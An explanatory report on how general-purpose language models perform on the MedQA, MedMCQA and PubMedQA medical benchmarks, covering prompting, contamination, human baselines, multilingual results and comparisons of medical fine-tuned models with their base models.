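# Reliability of language models on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA without medical fine-tuning

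## What do these benchmarks ask, and what does zero-shot transfer mean?

MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA are public benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with recorded answers, so anyone can use it to compare one model with another. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. MedMCQA comes mostly from practice material and past papers for India's postgraduate medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA from the abstracts of published medical studies. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) treats these three as the standard tests of medical question answering.

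Much of the interest concerns general models, which are language models that nobody has trained specially for medicine, although their training text includes medical writing. Applying such a model to medical questions without further preparation is usually called zero-shot transfer. Several general models now score above the human reference figure on MedQA. How much such a result proves depends on what the questions test, how the researchers prompted the model, and whose scores the human figure is based on.

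### A patient case, a fact and a study

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions that were free to read online. It has 61,097 questions in English and Chinese. Scores for language models usually refer to the 12,723 English questions, also known as MedQA-USMLE after the United States Medical Licensing Examination. These came from three exam-preparation websites (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio). The collection mixes real exam questions with mock ones, so it is not an official exam paper.

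One example question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but recently had unprotected sex with someone else on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The reader must choose the most likely cause from chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia. Reaching it requires picking the useful findings out of a paragraph that also mentions an insulin pump and a mother with rheumatoid arthritis, then matching them to prior knowledge. Short cases like this, which give the patient details needed for an answer, are called vignettes. They made up 98 of 100 sampled English questions. Some need a further step. For example, one describes a man with signs of the nerve disease ALS and asks for the associated gene mutation without naming the disease.

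Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, assembled a much larger set of 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects. Most are very short. In one, the candidate must pick the true statement about the lower second milk molar from choices that compare the sizes of its cusps. This tests only recall of anatomy and involves no patient. Typing errors have garbled the choices, and all twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison missed the recorded answer. Ten of them chose the same other option, which shows why answer keys need checking. MedMCQA also contains questions on diagnosis and treatment, but Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, judged its questions to be more often about knowledge and MedQA's US questions to be more about problem-solving.

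PubMedQA tests reading comprehension. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) noticed that many research articles have a question as their title and answer it in the last lines of their abstract. They removed the conclusion, kept the rest of the abstract as context, and had two medical students label 1,000 such questions yes, no or maybe. (This is Qiao Jin, not the Di Jin who led MedQA.) Their example question is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The abstract reports that 16% of the statin group developed it, compared with 33% of the others, a statistically significant difference, and the recorded answer is yes.

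Under the labelling rules, that "yes" means only that the experiments in this one paper point towards yes, and the data here came from patients at a single hospital. An answer marked correct on PubMedQA can therefore be medically wrong if later and better studies disagree. Interpreting the abstracts is also often easier than it sounds. In a sample of 200 questions, nearly all required some reasoning about quantities, but in about three quarters of them the abstract already put the statistics into words, for instance by calling a rate "significantly lower".

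### Which questions count towards the score

A benchmark's questions are normally divided into a training split, from which models may learn, a validation or development split for making adjustments, and a test split for the final score. MedQA and PubMedQA scores come from the test splits. MedMCQA's test answers are not public, and researchers can get a test score only by submitting predictions to the official leaderboard, so most report accuracy on the validation split.

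MedMCQA scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the papers may use different questions. Some teams use all 4,183 validation questions. Liévin and colleagues used a sample of 1,000, and Nananukul and Kejriwal reused that sample so that they could compare their results with the earlier ones. The validation and test splits also come from different exams. Pal and colleagues took the validation questions from the NEET exam and the test questions from the AIIMS exam, which they inferred was harder because its papers had a wider vocabulary. Yet when Liévin and colleagues tested Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model, it scored 62.7% on the test split and 59.7% on the validation sample. Two MedMCQA scores can therefore differ by three points even when the model and method are the same.

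| Benchmark | Questions usually scored | Average length | Answers on offer | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, English | 1,273 (test) | 117 words | four options | 25% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 (validation) or a sample of 1,000 | 13 words | four options | 25% |
| PubMedQA | 500 (test) | 253 words, including the abstract | yes, no, maybe | 33% |

PubMedQA has variants too. In the standard setting, the model sees the abstract without its conclusion. Jin and colleagues also defined an easier setting that includes the conclusion. The appendix to *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes a version that provides no abstract, so the system has to search the literature for evidence. Because that version tests retrieval as well as reading, its scores are not directly comparable with the standard ones.

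### Accuracy and the chance level

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the answer key. The chance level is the accuracy that blind guessing would earn. If a model knows a share $p$ of the answers and guesses blindly among $k$ choices on all the others, its expected accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{k}.$$

On a four-option test, a score of 60% would then correspond to knowing about 47% of the answers. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models also have partial knowledge. For PubMedQA, the 33% floor is too low, because 55.2% of the answers are "yes" and a program that always replied "yes" would get that score.

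MedQA is used in two versions, one with four answer options per question and one with five, and their scores are not comparable. The source questions could have five options, but Di Jin and colleagues, citing fair-use law, deleted one wrong option at random from each English question and reported results on four. Some examples printed in their paper still show all five. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options and 68% with five. The gap is wider when the model can rule out some of the wrong options on the questions it has to guess. If it can rule out two of the four wrong options, it will guess correctly 33% of the time with five options. With four, the figure rises to about 42%, because half the time the deleted option is one the model could not rule out. The size of the advantage depends on the model, so no fixed correction converts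 one score into the other.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task or field. Prompting changes only the text that the model receives, not its weights.

A zero-shot prompt gives the model the question and instructions without worked examples, while a few-shot prompt starts with a handful of them. Either kind can elicit a chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. Liévin and colleagues first added the line "Let's think step by step" and let the model write, then prompted it again for a letter from A to D. Current models often reason this way without being prompted to because their developers have trained them to, so the distinction between direct and chain-of-thought prompting is less clear.

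Claims that a model did well "without fine-tuning" can cover quite different procedures. Codex scored 52.5% on MedQA with a plain zero-shot prompt and 56.6% with five worked examples. Combining five examples with chain of thought and taking the most common of 100 sampled answers to each question raised the score to 60.2%. None of these runs changed the model's weights, but only the last, which was not zero-shot, exceeded the customary pass mark of 60%.

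### Two meanings of zero-shot transfer

In the older meaning of zero-shot transfer, researchers train a model on general question-answering datasets, such as questions about encyclopedia passages, and then test whether its question-answering skill transfers to medical questions, without training it on any. The current meaning doesn't require that separate training stage. Researchers give a general model a medical question without worked examples and record its answer.

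Di Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their neural baselines on MedQA's training questions, and the best scored 36.7% on the English test. Later models were large enough to answer from a prompt instead. In 2022, Liévin and colleagues gave InstructGPT, a general model from OpenAI, a plain zero-shot prompt, and it scored 46.0%, slightly above the 44.6% of the best fine-tuned model of the older BERT type.

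A model tested by zero-shot transfer, in either sense, can already have learned some medicine from general text. BERT, the kind of model that researchers used to fine-tune for question answering, learned its language from books and Wikipedia, which contains a great deal of medicine. When Liévin and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to a direct prompt, InstructGPT's accuracy rose by 1.3 points on MedQA and 2.7 on MedMCQA, which suggests that Wikipedia contains some of the facts these exams test. Current general models have learned from far more of the web. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, selected a medical training corpus from ordinary web text without starting from a specialist collection.

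The benchmark questions may also be in the training data. MedQA and much of MedMCQA came from openly accessible websites, and the abstract conclusions that PubMedQA leaves out are freely available on PubMed. "Zero-shot" therefore describes only how researchers ran the test, not what the model had read before it, which for most commercial models only the developer can know.

Calling a model zero-shot is misleading if it has trained on the MedQA or MedMCQA training questions. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of a small model on 10,178 MedQA questions, 182,822 MedMCQA questions and 211,269 PubMedQA questions, then tested each copy on the matching benchmark. They describe the evaluation as zero-shot, and the prompts contained no worked examples, but each copy had already trained on thousands of questions in the same format, with answers. For MedQA, the training and test questions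 even come from the same websites, because the split was random. A good result would show that the model can learn a particular exam, but not that general ability carries over to medicine.

The same study also took the copy trained on MedMCQA and tested it on the medical subjects of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark on which it had not trained. This is closer to the older meaning of transfer because the model moved from one dataset to another, though the questions in both were medical. Even the copy that had not yet trained on any benchmark's questions had been trained further on medical text, which the team chose for its similarity to MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA questions.

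### Where the human reference scores come from

Papers on these benchmarks often compare models with the same few human reference scores: 60% to pass and 87% for an expert on MedQA, 50% to pass and 90% for an expert on MedMCQA, and 78% on PubMedQA. Liévin and colleagues list them in one table, and Nananukul and Kejriwal still used them in 2026. The scores have quite different origins, although they look like measurements of the same thing.

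The 60% and 87% human scores for MedQA do not come from the MedQA paper. Di Jin and colleagues deliberately left out a human score because they thought examinees vary too much, with the best students getting almost everything right and the weakest failing. The 60% is roughly the share of correct answers needed to pass the US exam. The 87% expert score is less certain than its constant use suggests. Liévin and colleagues apply it to both MedQA and the licensing questions in MMLU, but Codex scored about 13 points lower on MedQA. The two sets are therefore not equally hard, at least for a model, and one expert score is unlikely to be accurate for both. A model that scores 90% on MedQA has beaten a general reference score for exam performance, and no group of doctors has answered the same 1,273 questions for comparison.

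For MedMCQA, Pal and colleagues write, without citing a source, that "merit candidates" in the Indian exams average 90% of the marks. The phrase seems to mean the top-ranked candidates, who set a high standard but are not the same as practising specialists. Those candidates also sat complete exams, whereas the benchmark leaves out every question that depends on an image or a table. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how very well-prepared candidates score.

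PubMedQA has the best-documented human performance figure, but it comes from one medical student. Two students labelled the questions, and only one of them could read each abstract's conclusion. The other agreed with the final label on 78.0% of the test questions. Qiao Jin and colleagues call this a lower bound on human performance, since several annotators together would probably do better. However, the same student helped settle the final labels, which biases the figure upward. With 500 test questions, sampling error alone is about 3.6 points either way, so a model that scores 80% has not clearly beaten this student.

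The other student could read the paper's own conclusion but still matched the final label only 90.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from the difficulty of reducing a research finding to yes, no or maybe, so scores close to 100% are an unrealistic target.

*MedXpertQA* (2025), a later and harder medical benchmark, has a firmer human baseline. Its human score comes from recorded answers by senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams, and a large portion of its questions have at least 500 responses each. These respondents, whom *MedXpertQA* calls "Expert (Pre-Licensed)", averaged about 43%.

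## How well do models without medical fine-tuning score?

The best general models now correctly answer about 95% of MedQA's English questions, 84% of MedMCQA's and 82% of PubMedQA's. In 2022, models given a plain zero-shot prompt did not reach the 60% pass mark on MedQA. Models have improved a great deal since then, but some of the rise in published scores comes from more elaborate prompting, and comparisons over time often don't separate the two effects.

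### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Before 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a question-answering model for each new kind of question. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could attempt many tasks from instructions and a few examples in its prompt. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, scored 46.0% zero-shot on MedQA, not far behind the 50.3% that Nananukul and Kejriwal list as the best fine-tuned result of 2022.

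Codex set the next record with 60.2%. Google's Flan-PaLM then scored 67.6%, according to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022). Both relied heavily on worked examples, chain-of-thought prompting and a vote among repeated answers, so neither record is a zero-shot result.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 with prompts kept as simple as possible. The zero-shot prompt contained a one-line introduction, the question and its options. A software setting made the model reply with a single letter, so it could not write out its reasoning first. On two sets of official practice questions for the US licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 83.8% and 84.3%, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 49.1% and 56.9%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised both GPT-4 scores to about 86.7%. The paper's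 introduction presents these higher scores as zero-shot, and only its results tables show that the prompts included worked examples.

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) quotes published zero-shot MedQA scores for GPT-4 of 78.9% with four answer options and 74.7% with five. Removing one wrong option therefore raised GPT-4's score by 4.2 points, and it raised the score of the weaker GPT-3.5 by 6.2 points. Later papers often give GPT-4's MedQA score as 86.1%. That is seven points above its zero-shot score with four options, so it must come from a more helpful prompt or a different version of the model.

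| Model | Year | MedQA, four options | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 46.0% | zero-shot |
| Codex | 2022 | 52.5% | zero-shot |
| Codex | 2022 | 60.2% | worked examples, chain of thought, 100 samples |
| Flan-PaLM | 2022 | 67.6% | worked examples, chain of thought, repeated samples |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 50.8% | zero-shot |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 78.9% | zero-shot |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.1% | not a plain zero-shot run |

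Among the zero-shot results alone, the big change is the 28-point jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Better prompting cannot explain that one.

### Scores in 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models in September 2026. They chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers, then added two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Twelve of the fourteen are general models, and the other two are Google's MedGemma medical models. Every model received the same prompt, with the temperature set to 0, which minimizes random variation in the answers. Of the 3,076 questions, 1,273 came from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets, a newer set in the style of the US exam.

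The table gives the accuracy of nine of the general models in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 (93.3–95.8) | 83.8 (81.4–86.0) | 81.6 (78.0–84.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 (93.3–95.8) | 83.8 (81.4–86.0) | 78.0 (74.2–81.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4 (93.0–95.6) | 82.4 (79.9–84.6) | 76.0 (72.1–79.5) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9 (90.3–93.3) | 74.1 (71.3–76.7) | 80.8 (77.1–84.0) |
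| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6 (88.8–92.1) | 75.5 (72.7–78.1) | 78.4 (74.6–81.8) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9 (88.1–91.4) | 79.4 (76.8–81.8) | 80.8 (77.1–84.0) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8 (86.9–90.4) | 80.8 (78.2–83.1) | 77.4 (73.5–80.8) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3 (83.3–87.1) | 68.8 (65.9–71.6) | 75.0 (71.0–78.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 (64.9–70.0) | 58.4 (55.3–61.4) | 77.8 (74.0–81.2) |

All fourteen models passed MedQA's 60% mark. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than Codex had with 100 attempts at each question. Nine of the twelve general models also beat the 87% expert figure, though the interval for one of them, Mistral Large 3, starts just below it. On MedMCQA, no model came within six points of the 90% reference. On PubMedQA, the best model beat the 78% human figure by 3.6 points, but its interval starts at 78.0%.

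These scores may not be zero-shot. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe giving each model the question and its options and mention no worked examples, but they never call their runs zero-shot, and their cost records suggest a long prompt. Mistral Large 3 used 5.17 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and cost 2.96 dollars in total. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests language models, lists the model's price as 50 cents per million tokens read and 1.50 dollars per million written. If those prices applied, about 4.8 million of the tokens were in the prompts, or nearly 1,600 per question. That is several times the length of even a PubMedQA abstract, and the extra text could be long instructions or worked examples. The results show what general models can do without medical fine-tuning, but calling them zero-shot scores would require checking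 the prompts.

Every model also scored lower on MedBullets, a similar set of questions, than on MedQA, by between 5.5 and 16.2 points. Both datasets consist largely of US-style patient cases, and the Medbullets website supplied some of MedQA's questions. The smaller models lost 12.3 points on average and the larger ones 7.7. The MedBullets questions have appeared since April 2022 and follow only the two later steps of the exam, so the drop could mean that they are less familiar to the models, harder, or both.

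Other leading commercial models score slightly higher on MedQA. When Vals AI last updated its leaderboard, in April 2026, OpenAI's o1 led 95 models with 96.5%, followed by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both at 96.4%. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on MedQA because it considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate strong models. The ranking supports this, since o1, a 2024 model, still places above models released more than a year later. However, only 13 of the 95 models score above 95%, so Vals AI overstates the case when it says that almost all recent models do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 92.1%.

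Scores from the two projects are not directly comparable. Vals AI drew a random sample of 2,000 MedQA questions, more than the English test split contains, so some must have come from other parts of the collection. GPT-OSS 120B still scored similarly in both projects, at 91.4% and 90.6%, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% and 89.9%, a gap too large for a different sample of questions to plausibly explain.

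Such gaps can arise when the testing software fails to recognise a model's answer. Vals AI lists Command R+ at 2.7%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing, and notes that the model had trouble answering in the required format. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models for *Medmarks*. In their early trials, correct answers lost marks because of formatting, and even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. They wrote a more tolerant grader, which accepts the letter, the text of the option or both. A surprisingly low leaderboard score is worth checking against the model's output before anyone concludes that the model lacks medical knowledge.

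Only the strongest models score near the ceiling on MedQA. *Medmarks* tested a mix of small and large models, which averaged 78.4% on MedQA, 65.6% on MedMCQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark with around ten options per question.

### Why the leading models cannot be ranked

Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 1,205 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly, or 94.7%. A different set of 1,273 similar questions would have given a slightly different score. If the questions count as a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

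$$0.947 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.947 \times 0.053}{1273}} = 0.947 \pm 0.012,$$

or about 1.2 points either way. The published interval of 93.3% to 95.8% sits slightly lower because it matches the Wilson formula, which is more accurate for scores close to 100%.

GPT-5.6 Luna also got 1,205 questions right, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 1,202 and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 1,196, so first and fourth place are nine questions apart. Comparing overlapping intervals is a crude test here because all four models answered the same questions. A better test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A lead of nine would be statistically significant on that test only if there were no more than about 20 such questions. That is unlikely for two models that each made around 70 mistakes, unless their mistakes were nearly identical.

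The four leading models have similar total scores but disagree on 445 of the 3,076 questions across the four benchmarks. Combining models still adds little accuracy. A majority vote among twelve of the models scored 88.0% overall, compared with 88.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus alone. The best committee that Nananukul and Kejriwal could pick with hindsight reached 89.4%.

The intervals are wider on the smaller tests, at about ±2.3 points for the best MedMCQA score and ±3.4 points for the best PubMedQA score. They account only for chance variation in which questions are in the test. A different prompt, an incorrect answer key or earlier exposure to the questions could shift a score outside its interval.

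### Why the three benchmarks have progressed differently

Since Codex, the best score has risen by 34.5 points on MedQA, 24.1 on MedMCQA and 3.4 on PubMedQA. Nearly all of the PubMedQA gain came by 2023. The best PubMedQA score in 2026 is 0.4 points higher than GPT-4's, or two more correct answers on a 500-question test.

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with worked examples, 2022 | 60.2% | 59.7% | 78.2% |
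| GPT-4, 2023 | 86.1% | 73.7% | 81.2% |
| Best model, 2026 | 94.7% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| Human expert reference | 87% | 90% | 78% |
| Questions that twelve 2026 models all missed | 0.9% | 4.8% | 8.4% |

One likely reason for the difference between MedQA and MedMCQA is that reasoning helps more on patient cases than on isolated facts. Qwen 3.5 9B, with 9 billion parameters, beat the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 by 3.1 points on MedQA but lost to it by 6.7 points on MedMCQA. The smaller model ran in a mode that produces long reasoning before an answer, and it used more than three times as many tokens. A model can work towards a diagnosis from the details in a vignette, but reasoning helps little with a question about the cusps of a milk molar if the model never learned the anatomy. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view of Liévin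 and colleagues that MedQA tests problem-solving more and MedMCQA tests knowledge more.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the remaining gap on MedMCQA. Twelve models from six developers all missed the same 48 of the 1,000 questions, some of which have garbled options. The 90% target is a rough estimate, so the true distance to expert performance is unknown.

Models had much less room to improve on PubMedQA. Codex had already scored 78.2%, equal to the best fine-tuned model and just above the medical student's 78.0%. The abstract supplies most of the facts the model needs, so learning more medicine helps less. Within the six pairs of models from the same developer, the larger model led by 8.8 points on MedQA and 10.8 on MedMCQA, but by only 1.3 on PubMedQA. All fourteen models scored between 74.8% and 81.6% on PubMedQA. Llama 3.1 8B, which came last on MedQA by almost ten points, scored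 77.8%, slightly above DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Many of the remaining PubMedQA errors may persist however much models improve, because some answers depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that only MedQA is saturated, which is right if saturation means approaching 100%. But PubMedQA is no better than MedQA at distinguishing current models, and a score of 81% on it does little to show which model knows more medicine.

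### Scores in other languages

All the results so far come from questions in English. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, using four multiple-choice datasets and two on whether one statement follows from another. The six include MedQA but not MedMCQA or PubMedQA. Two bilingual medical experts checked each translated question and corrected it where necessary. A mistranslated question could otherwise make a model look less capable than it is.

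Averaged over the models and datasets, accuracy was 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English. It was about 6 points lower in Thai, Japanese and Chinese, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

The models behind these averages differed widely. The five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, each averaged between 79.0% and 84.0% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their averages in the other six languages. None of the open-weight or medical models averaged more than 60.0% in those three languages. Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how much a model's score dropped. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B scored 65.0% and 65.3% over all nine languages, but Qwen2.5-72B averaged 26.8 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six, compared with only 9.7 points lower for Gemma-3-27B.

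*HealMed* also asked ten of the models to answer questions in their own words, in what it describes as zero-shot runs. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. It scored 10.3% of the English answers below 3, compared with 47.2% of those in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Many of the weak answers had problems with medical terms or fluency, and some were partly or wholly in the wrong language. GPT-5.4 was an exception, averaging 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu and 4.31 in the other languages.

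A larger study, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared 56 models in 12 languages on the same six datasets. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, averaged about 77% across languages, and the worst about 15%. Nearly every model did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. On datasets originally written in English, scores were also lower in most other languages, even widely used ones such as Japanese. When the original was Spanish, scores in the widely used languages were much closer together. Some of the apparent advantage of English may therefore come from comparing original questions with translated ones.

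The two studies are not independent, because *HealMed* started from Yang and colleagues' translations for seven of its eight translated languages. In *HealMed*, the experts' corrections to the translations typically raised or lowered scores by 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. Errors of that size could easily change the ranking of two models with similar scores, but they are too small to explain most of a 28.9-point loss in Zulu.

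## Does medical training make a model more accurate than its general counterpart?

Training a general model on exam-style questions usually raises its score on those exams. Further training on medical text alone has added little, at least in the models that researchers have compared with the general models they were built from. There is much less evidence that either kind of training helps with clinical work, and in the best-known comparison with commercial clinical tools, general models did better.

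### Two kinds of medical training

Developers usually build a medical model by training a general one further. In continued pretraining, the model practices predicting the next word, as it did in its original training, but on a large body of medical text. Meditron, for example, is Meta's Llama 2 further trained on PubMed articles and clinical guidelines. Developers can also fine-tune a model on medical questions paired with answers.

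Many medical models combine the two. The training data for Clinical Camel, also built from Llama 2, included 20,000 PubMed articles, about 4,000 MedQA questions and a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This mixture makes a higher exam score harder to interpret, because the model may have learned more medicine, adapted to the style of the exam, memorised some questions or got better at following instructions.

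### Each medical model against its own base

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) ran the main controlled comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared each of seven medical language models with its base model, the general model it was built from. The two models in each pair have the same design and size and differ only in the additional training. The 13 tests were MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MedQA with four options, MedQA with five, and nine subjects from MMLU. Clinical Camel had been trained on MedQA questions, so the team excluded its two MedQA results, leaving 89 comparisons.

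The team chose a prompt separately for each model. They generated ten prompt formats at random, added a standard one, and drew ten sets of three worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations of format and examples on up to 500 validation questions and used the most accurate one in the final test. If a medical model's developers had recommended a format, the team used that and varied only the examples. For the zero-shot runs, they varied only the format.

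They then calculated the average difference in accuracy over the $n$ test questions,

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - g_i),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the medical model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and $g_i$ is the same for the general model. To see how much $d$ depends on the particular questions in the test, they redrew the questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated it each time. The middle 95% of the results gave a confidence interval. The medical model won if the whole interval was above zero and lost if it was all below. Anything else was a tie, which means only that the test could not separate the two models.

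| Medical model | Base model | Zero-shot: win / tie / loss (%) | Three examples: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 7.7 / 69.2 / 23.1 | 30.8 / 69.2 / 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 / 61.5 / 38.5 | 0 / 69.2 / 30.8 |
| Clinical Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B | 27.3 / 63.6 / 9.1 | 0 / 63.6 / 36.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 0 / 46.2 / 53.8 | 7.7 / 61.5 / 30.8 |
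| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 / 69.2 / 30.8 | 0 / 23.1 / 76.9 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 30.8 / 69.2 / 0 | 46.2 / 53.8 / 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 / 15.4 / 84.6 | 0 / 7.7 / 92.3 |

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, pooled these results. The medical models won 9.0% of the zero-shot comparisons, tied 56.2% and lost 34.8%. With three worked examples, they won 12.4%, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. The 2024 paper's totals differ slightly, such as 9.4% for zero-shot wins, because it averages the seven models' rates.

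Some of these few wins may be due to chance, because the team did not correct for running so many tests. If the two models in every pair were equally good, about two of the 89 comparisons would still come out as wins. BioMistral was the only model that won more often than it lost in both settings, but its scores were fairly low in absolute terms.

The gains may be small because the base models had already seen much of the same material. Nearly all the medical models trained mainly on PubMed, and public datasets commonly used to train general models often include PubMed text too. The results apply to open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Better data or a different training method could still produce larger gains.

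### How an unfair comparison creates a gain

Jeong and colleagues also repeated the comparison using the medical model's best prompt for both models in each pair. With separate prompts and three worked examples, Clinical Camel had won none of its 11 tests against Llama 2 and lost four. When both models used Clinical Camel's prompt, it won six and lost none. On one of these tests, the two models' best prompt formats had the same instruction and wording and, apart from the worked examples, differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer". Llama 2 itself was the same in both runs, so the new wins came from the change of prompt.

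Ignoring statistical uncertainty also inflates the number of wins. If any higher score counts as a win, a medical model that is no better than its base will still win about half the time. Combining this shortcut with the shared prompt raised the share of zero-shot wins from 9.0% to 74.2%.

A mismatched baseline can have the same effect. Meditron's developers fine-tuned their model on MedMCQA questions and compared it with Clinical Camel, which answered zero-shot, so Meditron's lead included the benefit of training for that exam. Jeong and colleagues checked how developers had tested nine families of medical models, including two that also handle images. The developers of six had compared their model with its base model, and none had tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

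Mismatches between the models compared can also hide a real gain from medical training. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026), Google's MedGemma 27B often ranked second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The medical and general models also differed in size and generation, and the paper warns that the result is not evidence that medical fine-tuning is ineffective.

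### Fine-tuning for exams and for clinical notes

To test whether continued pretraining is still useful as preparation for fine-tuning, the extended study fine-tuned both models in each pair on a benchmark's training questions and compared them on its test questions. The medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons and lost none, but their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. Those built from Llama 2 or Mistral generally won more often than those built from the newer Llama 3, which fits the idea that newer general models have already learned more of the material.

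The study also used eight datasets based on clinical notes, which doctors write about their patients. The tasks included finding out from a note whether a patient had diabetes, working out what an abbreviation meant and judging whether a statement followed from the text. This time the study covered ten medical models. After fine-tuning on these tasks, they won only 5 of 75 comparisons, tied 68 and lost 2, so they had almost none of the small advantage seen on exam questions.

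The team fine-tuned the models on each dataset separately, so this experiment does not show whether practice on exam questions helps with notes. The three Med42 models offer some indirect evidence, since their medical training included MedQA and MedMCQA questions. The team tested them on three of the note datasets with worked examples but no further fine-tuning. Med42-v1-70B won two and tied one, Med42-v2-8B won two and lost one, and Med42-v2-70B tied one and lost two. Their training also included medical flashcards and general instructions, so the wins may not be due to exam practice.

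### MedGemma against Gemma

The strongest evidence in favour of medical training comes from Google's MedGemma. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares it at two sizes with Gemma 3, the general model it was built from.

| Accuracy (%) | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedXpertQA, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.4 | 45.7 | 68.4 | 11.6 |
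| MedGemma 4B | 64.1 | 55.7 | 73.4 | 14.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9 | 62.6 | 73.4 | 15.7 |
| MedGemma 27B Text | 86.2 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 25.7 |

MedGemma's gains of 10 to 12 points on MedQA and MedMCQA are far larger than the 1.6 points that Jeong and colleagues measured. But MedGemma was trained on the training questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, though its scores come from separate test questions. It learned through distillation, using a larger general model's answers and the probabilities that model gave to each possible next word.

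The team added about 200,000 synthetic questions. They gave Google's Gemini model five random MedQA training questions at a time and asked for new ones based on them. They then grouped the new questions by wording and sampled evenly across the groups to keep the set varied. Much of MedGemma's training therefore resembled MedQA even where it didn't use MedQA's own questions.

MedGemma's 27B text model had no continued pretraining, and the 4B model's continued pretraining added medical images with accompanying text, not medical text alone. The models' exam gains are therefore mainly evidence that fine-tuning on questions helps, and they do not contradict the finding that extra medical text adds little.

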